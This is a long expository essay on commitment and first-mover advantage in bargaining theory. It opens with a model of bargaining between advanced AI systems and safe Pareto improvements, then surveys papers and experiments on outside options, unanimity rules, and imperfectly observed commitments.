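Another response is to drop the assumption that the parties reach an equilibrium. Anthony DiGiovanni did this in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) for advanced AI systems that may be able to make commitments that people can't. He had in mind disputes over things like computing power, legal settlements and space colonization.

His model has two agents, Alice and Bob, and two phases. The second phase begins once each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. Each agent then follows its program, which determines its demands and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as walking away or fighting. The programs can respond to information about each other.

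DiGiovanni gives a simplified example of a program for Alice. If she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept her demands if she stuck to them, she demands everything. Otherwise, she accepts no less than 50 per cent and fights if they disagree.

| What Bob's program does | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepts any demand that Alice sticks to | Alice gets everything |
| Insists on 50 per cent and accepts no less | They divide the resource equally |
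| Insists on 70 per cent and accepts no less | They fight |

Alice's program exploits Bob if he would give in, but it does not give in if he demands too much. Refusing by policy could help Bob, because he gets half if Alice can't prove that he would yield, as long as he doesn't ask for more than half.

The first phase covers everything the agents do before their programs are fixed. They can commit to constraints on the programs they will use, control what they learn about each other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. They can commit in stages. Alice might at first promise only to follow a certain decision theory, or hand later decisions to a successor with certain values, and choose her full program after learning more about Bob. DiGiovanni counts a resolution to be updateless as such a commitment, setting aside whether an updateless agent needs commitments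 in the usual sense.

He does not assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other before they commit, so they may not reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Alice can settle for 50 or commit to demanding 80, which gets her nothing if Bob resists. Committing is the better bet if she thinks Bob is more than 62.5 per cent likely to give in. If Bob thinks the same about her, both commit to 80 and get nothing. Both choices were reasonable given what each agent believed, even though at least one of them had to be wrong about the other.

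Myerson's defence of equilibrium does not apply here, because it concerns parties who all believe the same prediction, and Alice and Bob make different ones. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), a summary of a paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, argues that greater intelligence might not make their predictions agree. Even very capable agents may start from different assumptions or take different shortcuts in their reasoning, and there may be no single rational way to play against another agent.

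DiGiovanni left the full argument for a later post. His model also omits private information, reputation, commitments that might fail, and the choices of the people who build the systems. The model is better at describing how bargaining could go wrong than at predicting how often that will happen.

### Making impasse less costly

If nobody can guarantee compatible demands, the parties can still try to reduce the damage when their demands clash. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the *safe Pareto improvement*. This is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off than under their original strategies, whatever those strategies were. (A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.)

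Simulated conflict is the easiest example. Two countries dispute a territory worth 100 units and will go to war if they can't agree. Each would lose 50 units by fighting and has an even chance of winning the territory, so each gets zero on average from a war. They could agree to bargain exactly as before, but to draw lots with the same odds instead of fighting if bargaining fails. If both demand 80 units, bargaining fails and each now gets 50 on average instead of zero. If one gives in, there is no lottery, and the outcome is the same as without the agreement.

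The two countries don't have to agree on what is fair. If the first country would have won the war 70 per cent of the time, it gets a 70 per cent chance in the lottery. On average, war would have given the countries 20 and −20 units, and the lottery gives them 70 and 30. The stronger country keeps its advantage, and each saves the 50 units it would have spent on fighting.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, set out a programme of work on such arrangements in April 2026. Besides simulated conflict, it describes *surrogate goals*. An agent designs its successor to care slightly more about a new goal than about the original one, so that anyone threatening the successor will threaten the new goal instead. The successor concedes as much as it would have before, but if someone carries out the threat, the original goal is unharmed.

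However, making an impasse less harmful also makes it more attractive to risk one. When failure meant a war worth nothing to either side, demanding 80 instead of settling for 50 made sense only if the other side was at least 62.5 per cent likely to give in. With an even lottery as the fallback, the first country gets 80 if the other gives in and an average of 50 if it does not, so demanding 80 is worthwhile however small the chance of success. A country that expects its rival to reason this way may prefer not to take part.

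Each side can therefore agree to take part only if the other does not raise its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two ways to define this condition. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that always demands 60, but would have demanded only 50 without the prospect of a lottery, meets the first condition and fails the second. The Center considers it an open question whether the second is necessary.

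DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each party has an incentive to adopt a program that limits the damage. If all do so, none ends up worse off than under its least preferred efficient agreement. In the territorial dispute, that agreement gives the other side everything, so each party is guaranteed at least zero. This guarantee would be valuable if each country lost 100 units by fighting, because a war would then leave each with −50 on average. It adds nothing when A and B are dividing 100 units, because an impasse already gives them zero.

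The proof assumes that the parties choose their programs independently, that each can see exactly how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and that neither expects the other to punish it for offering a better fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the first assumption may be unnecessary, but says it still needs to check this.

Safe Pareto improvements do not settle the division, so the countries still have to decide what to demand, and the one that binds itself first may still get more. They may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, because different kinds of fallback can favour different countries. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this as a new version of the problem of choosing among equilibria.

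### Parties that cannot be influenced

A policy of refusal deters a demand only if the party making the demand could have taken the policy into account. A driver should swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, because a policy of not swerving does not make boulders less likely to roll towards the car. Similarly, B's policy cannot deter a party that is too simple to consider it, or that bound itself too early to know about it. Critics of random refusal conclude that A can still profit by making itself into such a party.

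Supporters answer that B should consider how A became like a boulder. If A bound itself because it expected others to swerve, B's refusal responds to that earlier decision. Companies do something similar when they assign complaints to staff who have no authority to change the terms. A customer who wants to discourage this has to treat the fixed terms as the company's choice, even though the person on the telephone can't change them.

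B also has to recognise demands that don't depend on its policy. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is giving a warning in Schelling's sense, because repossession is in the bank's own interest. An owner with a policy of ignoring the warning would lose the house.

The harder case is a party that did want to exploit others but bound itself without knowing how they would respond. In April 2025, a writer on the forum LessWrong ran into this problem when he proposed a solution to commitment races. Each party would commit to a moderate share before looking at the other's commitment, and would punish the other only mildly if the two shares added up to slightly more than the whole. If both committed to 51 per cent of a pie, for example, the punishments would leave each with 47 per cent instead of nothing. He argued that neither party needed to hurry, because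 each could avoid learning about the other's commitment until it had made its own. On 13 April he put the chance that this would work at 75 per cent.

Three days later he reported a potentially fatal flaw. A party following his scheme could make an exception and give in to anyone who became unyielding before realising that the exception would exist. The exception helps the party when it meets such opponents, and does not seem to encourage them, since they did not act in response to it. But if all careful parties make the exception, those who bind themselves early, without knowing of it, get what they demand, and the commitment race starts again. He still thought his scheme would stop small overlaps from turning into disasters, but no longer thought it would remove the reward for committing first.

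Such exceptions might not last. If early commitment regularly worked, more parties would try it, and those they met would become suspicious of anyone who claimed to have been bound all along, so the advantage would shrink. This is plausible where parties meet often and can learn from what happened to others, but it offers B little protection in a single encounter with a party that bound itself before it knew anything about B.

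## Whether the committed party's consent is necessary

The first-mover argument assumes that B has to deal with A, the party that has bound itself, to get any of the surplus. If B can do without A, B is much safer against A's commitment, whatever B's policy.

### The landowner's limit

A builder has a project that would earn 120 units, but she needs a plot of land. If only one landowner has a suitable plot and he binds himself first, he can demand 119. The builder accepts, because otherwise she gets nothing.

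Now suppose the town will give the builder another plot for free, on which the project would earn only 90. If the landowner still demands 119, she builds on the town's plot and he gets nothing. He has to leave her more than 90, so he can demand at most 29. A bigger penalty for backing down would make him more certain to refuse less than 119, but this would not help him, because the builder no longer needs him to back down.

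The landowner's demand must stay below 30 because that is what the builder would lose by leaving him out. Game theorists call this amount his *marginal contribution*. A division is commonly considered stable if it is in the *core*, meaning that no group of parties could do better by leaving and dealing only with each other. A division that gives the landowner more than 30 is outside the core, since the builder would do better without him. According to *Bargaining with commitments* (Vidal-Puga, 2004), marginal contributions determine the whole core in three-player games if the core isn't empty.

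The order of commitments has a different effect when the second plot also has an owner who wants to be paid. If the owner of the poorer plot commits first and demands 40, the builder can gain 50 by buying from him, so the owner of the better plot can demand almost 70. If the owner of the better plot commits first and demands 40, his rival can make the sale by asking for 9. If the plots are equally good, whoever commits first loses the sale because the other owner can demand slightly less. Committing first helps a party whose consent is necessary, but parties who can replace each other generally do better to commit last.

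### Outside options

The town's plot is the builder's *outside option*, a deal with someone else that she can take instead of this one. Outside options limit a first mover's demand in the same way when only two parties are dividing a surplus. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they disagree. If C offers B a separate deal worth 30, A's best demand falls from 99 to 69.

B would rather deal with C than accept a share below 30, so it doesn't need a bond or a policy to refuse one. Its refusal is therefore a warning in Schelling's sense and passes Selten's test.

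An outside option can be worth more against a first mover than in ordinary bargaining. When A and B take turns making offers and each refusal reduces the value by a tenth, B gets about 47 units if it responds first. An option worth 30 adds nothing, because A knows B would not take it. Against a first mover, the same option raises B's share from 1 unit to 31.

C's offer has to stay open until B answers A. If it expires sooner, A can wait and then demand 99. A could also pay C to withdraw it, and would gain at any price below 30 units.

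### Several necessary parties

Suppose the project needs a lender as well as the builder and the only landowner, and earns nothing unless all three agree. The landowner commits first, the lender sees this and commits second, and the builder then accepts or refuses. Each would get nothing without the project.

The landowner can demand 118. That leaves 2 units, so the lender demands 1 and the builder accepts the other. The lender could bind itself to 50 instead, but that would only stop the project. Committing before the builder doesn't help the lender, because the landowner has already taken what the lender could have taken from the builder.

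If the landowner had demanded only 60, the lender would have demanded 59 and still left the builder with 1. A smaller demand by the first party therefore benefits only the second. If the lender would have 10 units without the project and the builder would have 20, the landowner has to leave them 11 and 21, and can take 88.

The first mover's share hardly falls as the number of necessary parties grows. If there are ten necessary parties and each gets nothing without a deal, the first to commit can take 111 of the 120 units. But if any two of three parties could carry out the project, the first to commit would have almost no power, since the other two could go ahead without it.

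### Unanimity and majority rule

In a group that votes, the voting rule determines whose consent is necessary. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) gives the example of governments that renegotiate their debts. Bonds under New York law require every creditor to agree to a change in the core payment terms, while bonds under English law require only a majority. A creditor who binds himself to accept nothing but full repayment can therefore block the change under New York law, but the other creditors can outvote him under English law.

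In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (2024; published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2025), Miettinen and Vanberg compared the two kinds of rule when every party can try to commit. In their model, three or more parties divide a surplus, and each round has two stages.

1. Each party declares a minimum share that it must receive in return for its vote. Each declaration binds with probability *q*, independently of the others. A party whose declaration fails has a "loophole" and can accept any offer.
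2. Everyone sees who is bound, and chance picks one party to propose a division. The others vote on it, and a bound party rejects any offer below its minimum.

If the proposal fails, all commitments lapse and a new round begins, but the delay makes the surplus worth less. Miettinen and Vanberg looked for subgame perfect equilibria in which the parties follow the same plan in every round.

Suppose three parties are dividing 120 units, and each round of delay destroys a tenth of the value. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which each party demands the most it could get if the other two were not bound. If each declaration binds half the time, that demand is about 54.5 units. When only A is bound, A gets 54.5, and B and C get 32.7 each, which is what they could expect from another round. Half the time, two or three parties are bound and the round ends without a deal. On average,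 the delay destroys about 9 per cent of the surplus.

No party gains by being the only one to lower its demand. B would have to cut its demand from 54.5 to 32.7 to make it compatible with A's, and waiting is already worth that much to B.

This equilibrium becomes far more wasteful when commitments are reliable. If declarations bind nine times in ten, the parties take about 36 rounds on average to agree and lose 78 per cent of the value.

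There may also be an equilibrium without delay, in which each party demands 40. But a party with a loophole will accept 36, because 40 units one round later are worth only 36 now. The proposer keeps the 4 units this saves. A might therefore demand 44, hoping to get those 4 units when someone else proposes. If A's declaration binds, there are two ways in which this can change what A gets:

- If B and C are also bound, the round ends without a deal and A loses 4 units. The probability of this is *q*².
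- If B or C has a loophole and A is not the proposer, A gains 4 units. The probability of this is ⅔(1 − *q*²).

The higher demand is worth making when the second probability exceeds the first, which happens if *q* is below √(2/5), or about 63 per cent. With *n* parties, an equilibrium without delay exists only if *q* is at least ((*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1))<sup>1/(*n* − 1)</sup>. The table gives this threshold for different group sizes, along with the outcome of the equilibrium with the toughest demands when declarations bind half the time.

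| Number of parties | Lowest *q* that allows agreement without delay | Toughest demands: chance of a deal per round | Toughest demands: average share of the value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 82% | 19% | 70% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 10% |
| 27 | 97% | about 1 in 5 million | almost none |

The threshold rises with the number of parties because it becomes more likely that at least one has a loophole, and so more tempting to bet on one. The European Union, which requires unanimity for some decisions, has twenty-seven member states. Below the threshold, every equilibrium involves some delay, although the loss is small if declarations rarely bind. Above it, the parties may agree at once or get stuck, and the model doesn't determine which.

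Under majority rule, the parties always agree at once. Suppose two votes out of three are enough, and each party has bound itself to demand 54.5 units. The proposer needs only one of the other two, so a party that had demanded slightly less would have been sure of a place in the deal. The parties therefore undercut each other until none demands more than another round would be worth to it. In this example, the proposer gives 36 units to one partner, keeps 84 and gives the third party nothing.

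Miettinen and Vanberg proved that delay disappears under every rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one of the parties to agree, because the others can leave out any single party that demands too much.

This doesn't make majority rule better in every respect. It gives the parties 84, 36 and 0 units, whereas under unanimity each can get 40 if all three are bound and nobody demands too much. Unanimity also protects the parties from decisions that would leave them worse off. In the 1960s, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that groups have to weigh this protection against the delay it causes, and the model covers only the delay. Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that EU governments reluctant to give up their vetoes might accept an all-but-one rule, which would expose them to less risk than the present majority rules.

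Delay can also be useful. As Miettinen and Vanberg explain, Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo showed in 2002 that a majority may agree too early when the surplus changes over time. Suppose three parties can divide 100 units now or 150 in the next round, and waiting again loses a tenth of the value. Waiting is then worth 45 to each on average. Under majority rule, the proposer can win one vote by offering 45 and keep 55, so it settles now. Under unanimity, it would need two votes and could keep only 10, so it waits, and the parties together get the equivalent of 135 units instead of 100.

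The link between unanimity and delay does not depend entirely on commitments, since Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) found a similar pattern in a model with private information. In a wide range of cases, a proposer under majority rule secures one responder's agreement immediately, but under unanimity it prefers a proposal that may fail.

Miettinen and Vanberg also note that the World Trade Organization's Doha talks failed, and EU decisions in sensitive areas stalled, after both organisations had taken in many new members. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because a larger membership also brings more varied interests, which could cause delay even without commitments. Their example of Turkey is closer to the model. Its president took a tough public position on Finland's and Sweden's bids to join NATO, and observers saw this as an attempt to extract concessions from the United States and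 other members. The tactic had a chance of working because NATO could not admit the two countries without Turkey's consent.

### Committing in turn

The parties in this model all make their declarations at the same time. Hang and Wen (2026), in *On unanimity bargaining with commitment*, had them do so one at a time, in random order, with each party seeing whether the earlier attempts had held. They found a single equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current situation, and in that equilibrium the parties agree immediately, even under unanimity. The first party to commit successfully becomes, in effect, the proposer, and those who follow don't try to demand more than they would get by waiting. The result still holds if the parties differ in patience, ability to commit or chance of being the proposer.

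Suppose A, B and C have one round to agree on how to divide 120 units, and all get nothing unless all three agree. Each attempt to commit holds half the time, and a party agrees if it would get nothing either way. If all three try at the same time to commit to taking everything, they reach a deal only when at most one of them is bound. That happens half the time, so on average each gets 20 units and half the surplus is lost.

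The parties could instead try to commit one at a time, starting with A. If A's commitment holds, B and C see this and give way. If it fails, B tries, and if B fails too, C tries. If all three fail, a randomly chosen proposer takes everything. A averages 65 units, B 35 and C 20, so none of the surplus is lost. Even C, who goes last, does as well as when all three commit at once.

B gives way because it knows that A is bound. If B could see only that A had tried to bind itself, B would have nothing to lose by trying too, in case A had failed. C could reason the same way, and the parties would again lose half the surplus on average.

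This may explain an apparent conflict between the two papers. In a footnote, Miettinen and Vanberg report that taking turns doesn't always prevent delay among three parties, because an efficient equilibrium still requires commitments that are likely enough to hold. Hang and Wen's parties see whether each attempt succeeded before the next attempt. If Miettinen and Vanberg had in mind parties who see only that others have tried, both results could be right.

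Hang and Wen conclude that simultaneous commitment, not unanimity itself, causes the delay. But unanimity is still why the first party to bind itself can take so much. Their procedure replaces deadlock with Schelling's first-mover advantage and decides by lot who gets it. If nothing enforced the order, the difference between A's 65 units and C's 20 would give every party a reason to commit before its turn.

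Meeting more often could help too, though less reliably. If rounds are closer together, there is less time for a loophole to appear between a declaration and the vote, so counting on one is less attractive. Miettinen and Vanberg show that when the gap between rounds is short enough, an equilibrium with immediate agreement always exists. However, the equilibrium with the toughest demands also survives and becomes even more wasteful, because agreement then requires all but one of the parties to have loopholes in the same round. The result also assumes that the parties can renew their commitments before every round, however soon it comes. In practice, they may need time to stir up public opinion again.

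Becoming the proposer may be worth less in practice than in theory. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports experiments in which first proposers took a much smaller share than standard theory predicts. In some of the games, their share also fell as the number of possible rounds increased, which the theory did not predict.

### Committing to a partner

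Parties can also commit to bargain only with each other, which makes each necessary to the other. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, tested the effect of such commitments with 432 students at the University of Valencia.

The students bargained in groups of five or seven over 100 points, for ten rounds. Each belonged to a party that had as many votes as members, and a deal required a majority of the votes. One member of each party, picked at random, negotiated for it, and its members shared its points equally. In the groups of five, one party had one vote and two parties had two votes each. Any two parties could form a majority, so the smallest was as useful a partner as the others. It should get 50 points in a deal with either if it could play them off against each other, but 33 if the partners split the points in proportion to their votes.

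During the first minute, the negotiators could discuss divisions but not accept them. The experiment had three versions, which differed in whether and when the negotiators could commit to a coalition before agreeing on a division. Once they committed to a coalition, only its members could continue bargaining.

| When parties could commit to a coalition | Negotiations in which they did | Median distance from a division by votes | Weight of votes | Weight of alternatives |
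|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 9.0 points | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| After the first minute | 24% | 8.1 points | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| From the start | 88% | 2.3 points | 0.69 | 0.19 |

The last two columns come from a statistical model of the points won by the party whose proposal succeeded. They show how closely that party's share followed its votes and its ability to form other majorities, respectively. When the parties could commit to a coalition from the start, votes mattered much more and other possible majorities much less. A party in a committed coalition could no longer threaten to leave, so it had no outside option. Bargaining also took about 42 seconds longer after a commitment, since members could hold out without fear that the others would replace them.

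Small parties had a reason to accept this. Without an early commitment, they averaged a third of the points in the groups of five and a sixth in the groups of seven, counting the times the others left them out. By committing early, they got 7.6 points more than that. Small parties that waited and did get into a deal got 12.5 points more, but they risked getting nothing by waiting.

Nobody in this experiment could commit to a minimum share, so the experiment doesn't directly test the limit on the landowner's demand. It does show that people will give up part of a possible gain to avoid being replaced. It also shows that a party can't get almost everything just because its consent is necessary. Each party in a two-party coalition needed the other's consent, but neither could bind itself to a demand, and they usually divided the points in proportion to how many members each had.

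Kamm and Siegenthaler note that earlier research on coalition governments in 14 West European countries, which used ministries instead of points, found similar weights for votes and alternatives. Parties there may also choose their partners before dividing the posts, but the similarity alone can't show that this is the reason.

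## Whether the commitment is seen in time

Even a party whose consent is necessary gains nothing from a commitment that the other side doesn't know about, because the other side acts only on what it believes. If A binds itself to 80 of the 100 units without B's knowledge, and B then binds itself to 50, both get nothing. If A hadn't bound itself, it could have taken the other 50.

If B settled for 20 because it guessed that A would commit to 80, it would have settled for 20 even if A had done nothing.

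### Bargaining by letter

Schelling pointed out that even in the "cross my heart" culture, parties who bargain by letter can reach an impasse, because an offer binds its author as soon as it is signed, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives.

In the earlier house sale, the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $15,000 to the seller. The buyer can sign a letter offering $16,000 or wait, and the seller can sign one asking for $19,000 or wait. If only one signs, the other accepts that price when the letter arrives. If neither signs, we assume they agree on $17,500. The table shows the buyer's gain first and the seller's second.

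| | Seller waits | Seller signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer waits** | $2,500, $2,500 | $1,000, $4,000 |
| **Buyer signs** | $4,000, $1,000 | 0, 0 |

The buyer does better on average by signing if he thinks the seller is less than 60 per cent likely to sign, and the same is true for the seller. If each signs with a probability of exactly 60 per cent, neither can do better by changing his plan. They then fail to trade 36 per cent of the time, and each gains $1,600 on average, compared with $2,500 if both waited.

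Suppose the buyer is travelling and can post letters but not receive them, and the seller knows this. A letter from the seller can't stop the buyer from signing a commitment, so the seller can avoid a clash only by not committing himself. Schelling concluded that the party who cannot receive messages may well have the advantage, provided the other party knows about it. Ignorance can help the buyer in the same way. If commitments require special ceremonies, the seller's ceremony won't deter a buyer who doesn't recognise it. If the seller realises this, he knows that only his own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

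### A report that is occasionally wrong

The recipient of a letter knows exactly what its author signed. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the follower always receives a report of the leader's move, but the report is occasionally wrong. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, with the leader's first. The names of the moves here are only for convenience.

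| | Yield | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Tough** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Soft** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Soft because Soft gives it one unit more than Tough whatever the follower does. The follower therefore resists, and both get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move perfectly, the leader plays Tough, the follower yields, and the leader gets 5.

Suppose instead that the follower receives a report that is right 99 times in 100. If the leader were certain to play Tough, the follower would expect this, treat any report of Soft as an error, and yield regardless. The leader would then do better to play Soft and get 6, so it can't be certain to play Tough in equilibrium.

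However, there is only one *pure-strategy equilibrium*, meaning one in which neither party randomises, and in it the leader plays Soft. The follower resists regardless of the report, so the leader would get only 3 by switching to Tough. The outcome is the same as in simultaneous play.

Bagwell's result is general. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) restates it for games where the follower always has a single best reply. In these games, the pure-strategy equilibria with an unreliable report are exactly those of simultaneous play, whatever the error rate. When observation is perfect, a report of Soft proves that the leader played Soft, even if the follower was sure it wouldn't. But if even one report in a million is wrong, a follower who is certain of the leader's move can treat a report of any other move as a mistake.

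The result is less damaging to a first mover when A and B are dividing 100 units, because the simultaneous version of that game is the Nash demand game, in which every exact split is an equilibrium. If B is certain that A will demand 99, B demands 1 whatever it hears, so A does best to demand 99. But if B is certain that A will demand 50, B treats a report of 99 as a mistake and still demands 50, so A can get no more than 50. A might still get 99, but committing first no longer guarantees it. B's plan to demand 50 even after a report of 99 also passes Selten's test, because demanding 50 is B's best choice given what B believes.

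This applies only if B must choose its own demand based on a report. If A hands B a contract to accept or refuse, B can read the true terms before it chooses.

### A leader who randomises

Bagwell's claim that noise eliminates the first-mover advantage depends on considering only pure strategies. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected that when the noise is small, his example also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome.

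In that equilibrium, the leader plays Soft just often enough that the follower can't dismiss a report of it. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the leader plays Soft once in 100 games. In 10,000 games, the follower would receive 99 true reports of Soft and 99 false ones. After such a report, the follower is indifferent between yielding and resisting. It yields about half the time, which leaves the leader indifferent between Tough and Soft.

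| Reports that are wrong | Leader plays Tough | Follower yields after a report of Soft | Leader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 |

The leader keeps almost all of its advantage when reports are rarely wrong, and about two thirds of it when one report in five is wrong. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium disappears once more than a quarter of reports are wrong.

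There is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely plays Tough and gains almost nothing from moving first. Van Damme and Hurkens used a theory of how players choose among equilibria to argue for the one that favours the leader. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) analysed where various processes of learning and imitation would lead, using slightly different payoffs, and its results were less favourable to the leader. Only one process always led to the leader's outcome, and it assumed, somewhat unrealistically, that an infinite population continuously adjusts towards the best reply to current play. All the others could end at the outcome of simultaneous play, and some always did.

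Noise has a similar effect in games with more players. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that a pure equilibrium of the noiseless game may disappear when players observe commitments with even tiny errors. In almost all games, though, when the noise is small, the noisy game has equilibria close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game.

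### A cost of looking, and doubts about the leader

The follower may also have to pay to see the leader's move. Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied a follower that sees the move perfectly if it pays a small amount and learns nothing otherwise. The leader again loses its whole advantage in every pure-strategy equilibrium, however small the payment. A follower that is certain the leader will play Tough has no reason to pay to look, and if it doesn't look, the leader does better by playing Soft.

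Randomising can restore the advantage here too. Suppose looking costs the follower 0.01 units in Bagwell's example. If the leader plays Soft one time in 100, the follower is willing either to look or to yield without looking. If the follower looks half the time, the leader averages 5 units whether it plays Tough or Soft, which is what it gets under perfect observation.

This remedy isn't available everywhere. John Morgan and Felix Várdy showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's market, if the follower must pay a small cost to see the leader's move, both players get the same equilibrium payoffs as if the move were hidden. They also found that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

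Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) argued in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that all these results depend on a follower who is absolutely certain what the leader will do without seeing it. In practice, a follower nearly always has some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. It can therefore learn something by watching the leader's move, and a leader whose move may influence the follower can gain by committing.

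Oechssler and Schlag mention a result by Adolph that commitment regains its value if leaders sometimes make mistakes carrying out their plans. In Bagwell's example, suppose a leader who intends to play Tough plays Soft by accident 2 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of reports are wrong. Out of 10,000 games, the follower receives 198 true reports of Soft and 98 false ones. It should therefore believe a report of Soft and resist, which gives the leader a reason to stick to Tough. This works whenever the leader's mistakes are more common than errors in the reports.

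### What people do with unreliable reports

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction with 142 participants at Humboldt University in Berlin. Half were leaders and half were followers, and nobody met the same opponent twice. The payoffs had the same structure as Bagwell's. If the leader played Tough and the follower yielded, the leader got 4.80 German marks and the follower got 2.40. If the leader played Soft and the follower resisted, the leader got 3.20 and the follower got 4.80.

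In the versions with errors, the leader wrote a move on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the other move on the outside of the envelope. The follower had to choose a move before opening it. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each version played Tough.

| Reports that are wrong | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
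|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

With an error rate of 10 per cent, most leaders began with Soft, in line with Bagwell's result, but twice as many played Tough by the fifth round. Huck and Müller ran this version again for ten rounds with 11 new leaders. Three played Tough in the first round, and nine did in each of the last three rounds.

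When the error rate was 1 per cent, leaders played Tough more often than when there was no error. Huck and Müller think participants in the simpler, error-free version got bored and started to vary their choices.

Bagwell's pure-strategy equilibrium requires followers to resist whatever report they receive. In the versions with errors, followers resisted after only 16 of 212 reports of Tough. Huck and Müller explain that followers mostly believed the reports, and that leaders learned or anticipated this. With Bagwell's payoffs and an error rate of 1 per cent, a leader facing followers who believe every report averages 4.98 units by playing Tough and 4.02 by playing Soft. If leaders nearly always play Tough, followers lose very little by believing the reports, because they lose one unit to a false report of Soft only about once in 100 games.

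The results also fit the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured, but less closely. In the last round, leaders played Tough about as often as it predicts. With an error rate of 1 per cent, followers yielded only 4 of the 17 times a leader played Soft, whereas the equilibrium predicts about half. There are too few cases to be sure, but simple trust in the reports seems to explain this better than deliberate randomising.

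A first mover who wants 99 units out of 100 can take only limited reassurance from the experiment. Huck and Müller chose payoffs that left little room for concerns about fairness, because no outcome was equal and the two they compared were about equally unequal. They also gave each player only two options, and thought that with more options play might settle between the leader's outcome and the simultaneous-play outcome. In *Noisy leadership* (2002), another experiment on imperfect observation, punishments led leaders to behave more softly than theory predicts.

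### Staying out of reach

If B loses by learning of A's commitment, B may prefer to be unable to learn of it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer give an example with two firms. If the leader knows the follower can't see its output, each firm earns 6. If the leader knows the follower can see it, the leader produces more and earns 7, while the follower produces less and earns 2.

The follower is worse off because the leader knows that the follower can see the leader's commitment. If the leader wrongly believed that the follower couldn't see it, the follower could look without losing anything, so a promise not to look is unconvincing. The follower has to show the leader that it is unable to look.

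A leader may keep its first-mover advantage even when it isn't sure that the follower can see its output. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer show that if the leader thinks the probability that the follower can see is at least three quarters, there is a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the leader takes its full advantage. In that equilibrium, a follower who can't see assumes that the leader has produced more, and so produces less itself. To be sure of avoiding this kind of equilibrium, the follower must make the leader think there is more than a one-in-four chance that the follower can't see.

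Schelling saw the same defence against threats. A person who cannot receive messages, or who destroys the channel that would carry them, may deter a threat even if his motive is obvious, but he has to become unreachable before the other side commits itself. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't reach the victim's family. Schelling suggested a law that would immediately confine all interested friends and relatives after a kidnapping, so that kidnappers would have little hope of being paid, though he admitted that it might be impractical.

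Governments can protect themselves with less drastic measures. If two countries are negotiating over tariffs on cheese and cars, one may threaten to raise an unrelated tariff purely as a punishment. The threat is harder to use if the other country's negotiators have no authority even to consider other goods.

If both parties can stop receiving messages, both may do so. Suppose A and B can hear each other and are equally likely to commit first, so that each averages 50 units. If B alone stops receiving messages but can still send them, and A knows this, B can demand 99 and leave A with 1. If A stops receiving messages too, each has to make a demand without seeing the other's. They might then randomise between demanding 30 and 70, as in Rasmusen's equilibrium, and average 30 each.

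With these numbers, each party does better by cutting itself off, whether the other keeps listening (99 rather than 50) or not (30 rather than 1). Yet both would do better if both kept listening than if both cut themselves off. A party should keep listening to an unreachable opponent only if it expects that cutting itself off would almost certainly lead to an impasse.

### What it means to be first

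As in commitment races, who is first depends on what each party knows when it binds itself, not on the date. If the buyer signs on Monday and the seller signs on Wednesday, before the buyer's letter has arrived, both are bound but neither counts as first, and the buyer gains no advantage from signing two days earlier.

A commitment can affect bargaining before anyone makes it. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's board will meet next week, authorise up to $16,000 and then be out of reach for months. If he also can't reach the board before it meets, he should already plan on getting no more than $16,000.

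The timing of moves may still influence real people. Huck and Müller point to experiments, including work by Rapoport, on the physical timing of moves in games where timing should make no difference in theory. Moving earlier can help the parties settle on one of several equilibria, usually one that favors whoever went first. In the Nash demand game, where theory allows any exact split, A might therefore get more than half just because both parties know that A wrote down its demand first, even if B has not seen it.

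## Whether a commitment can be made unbreakable

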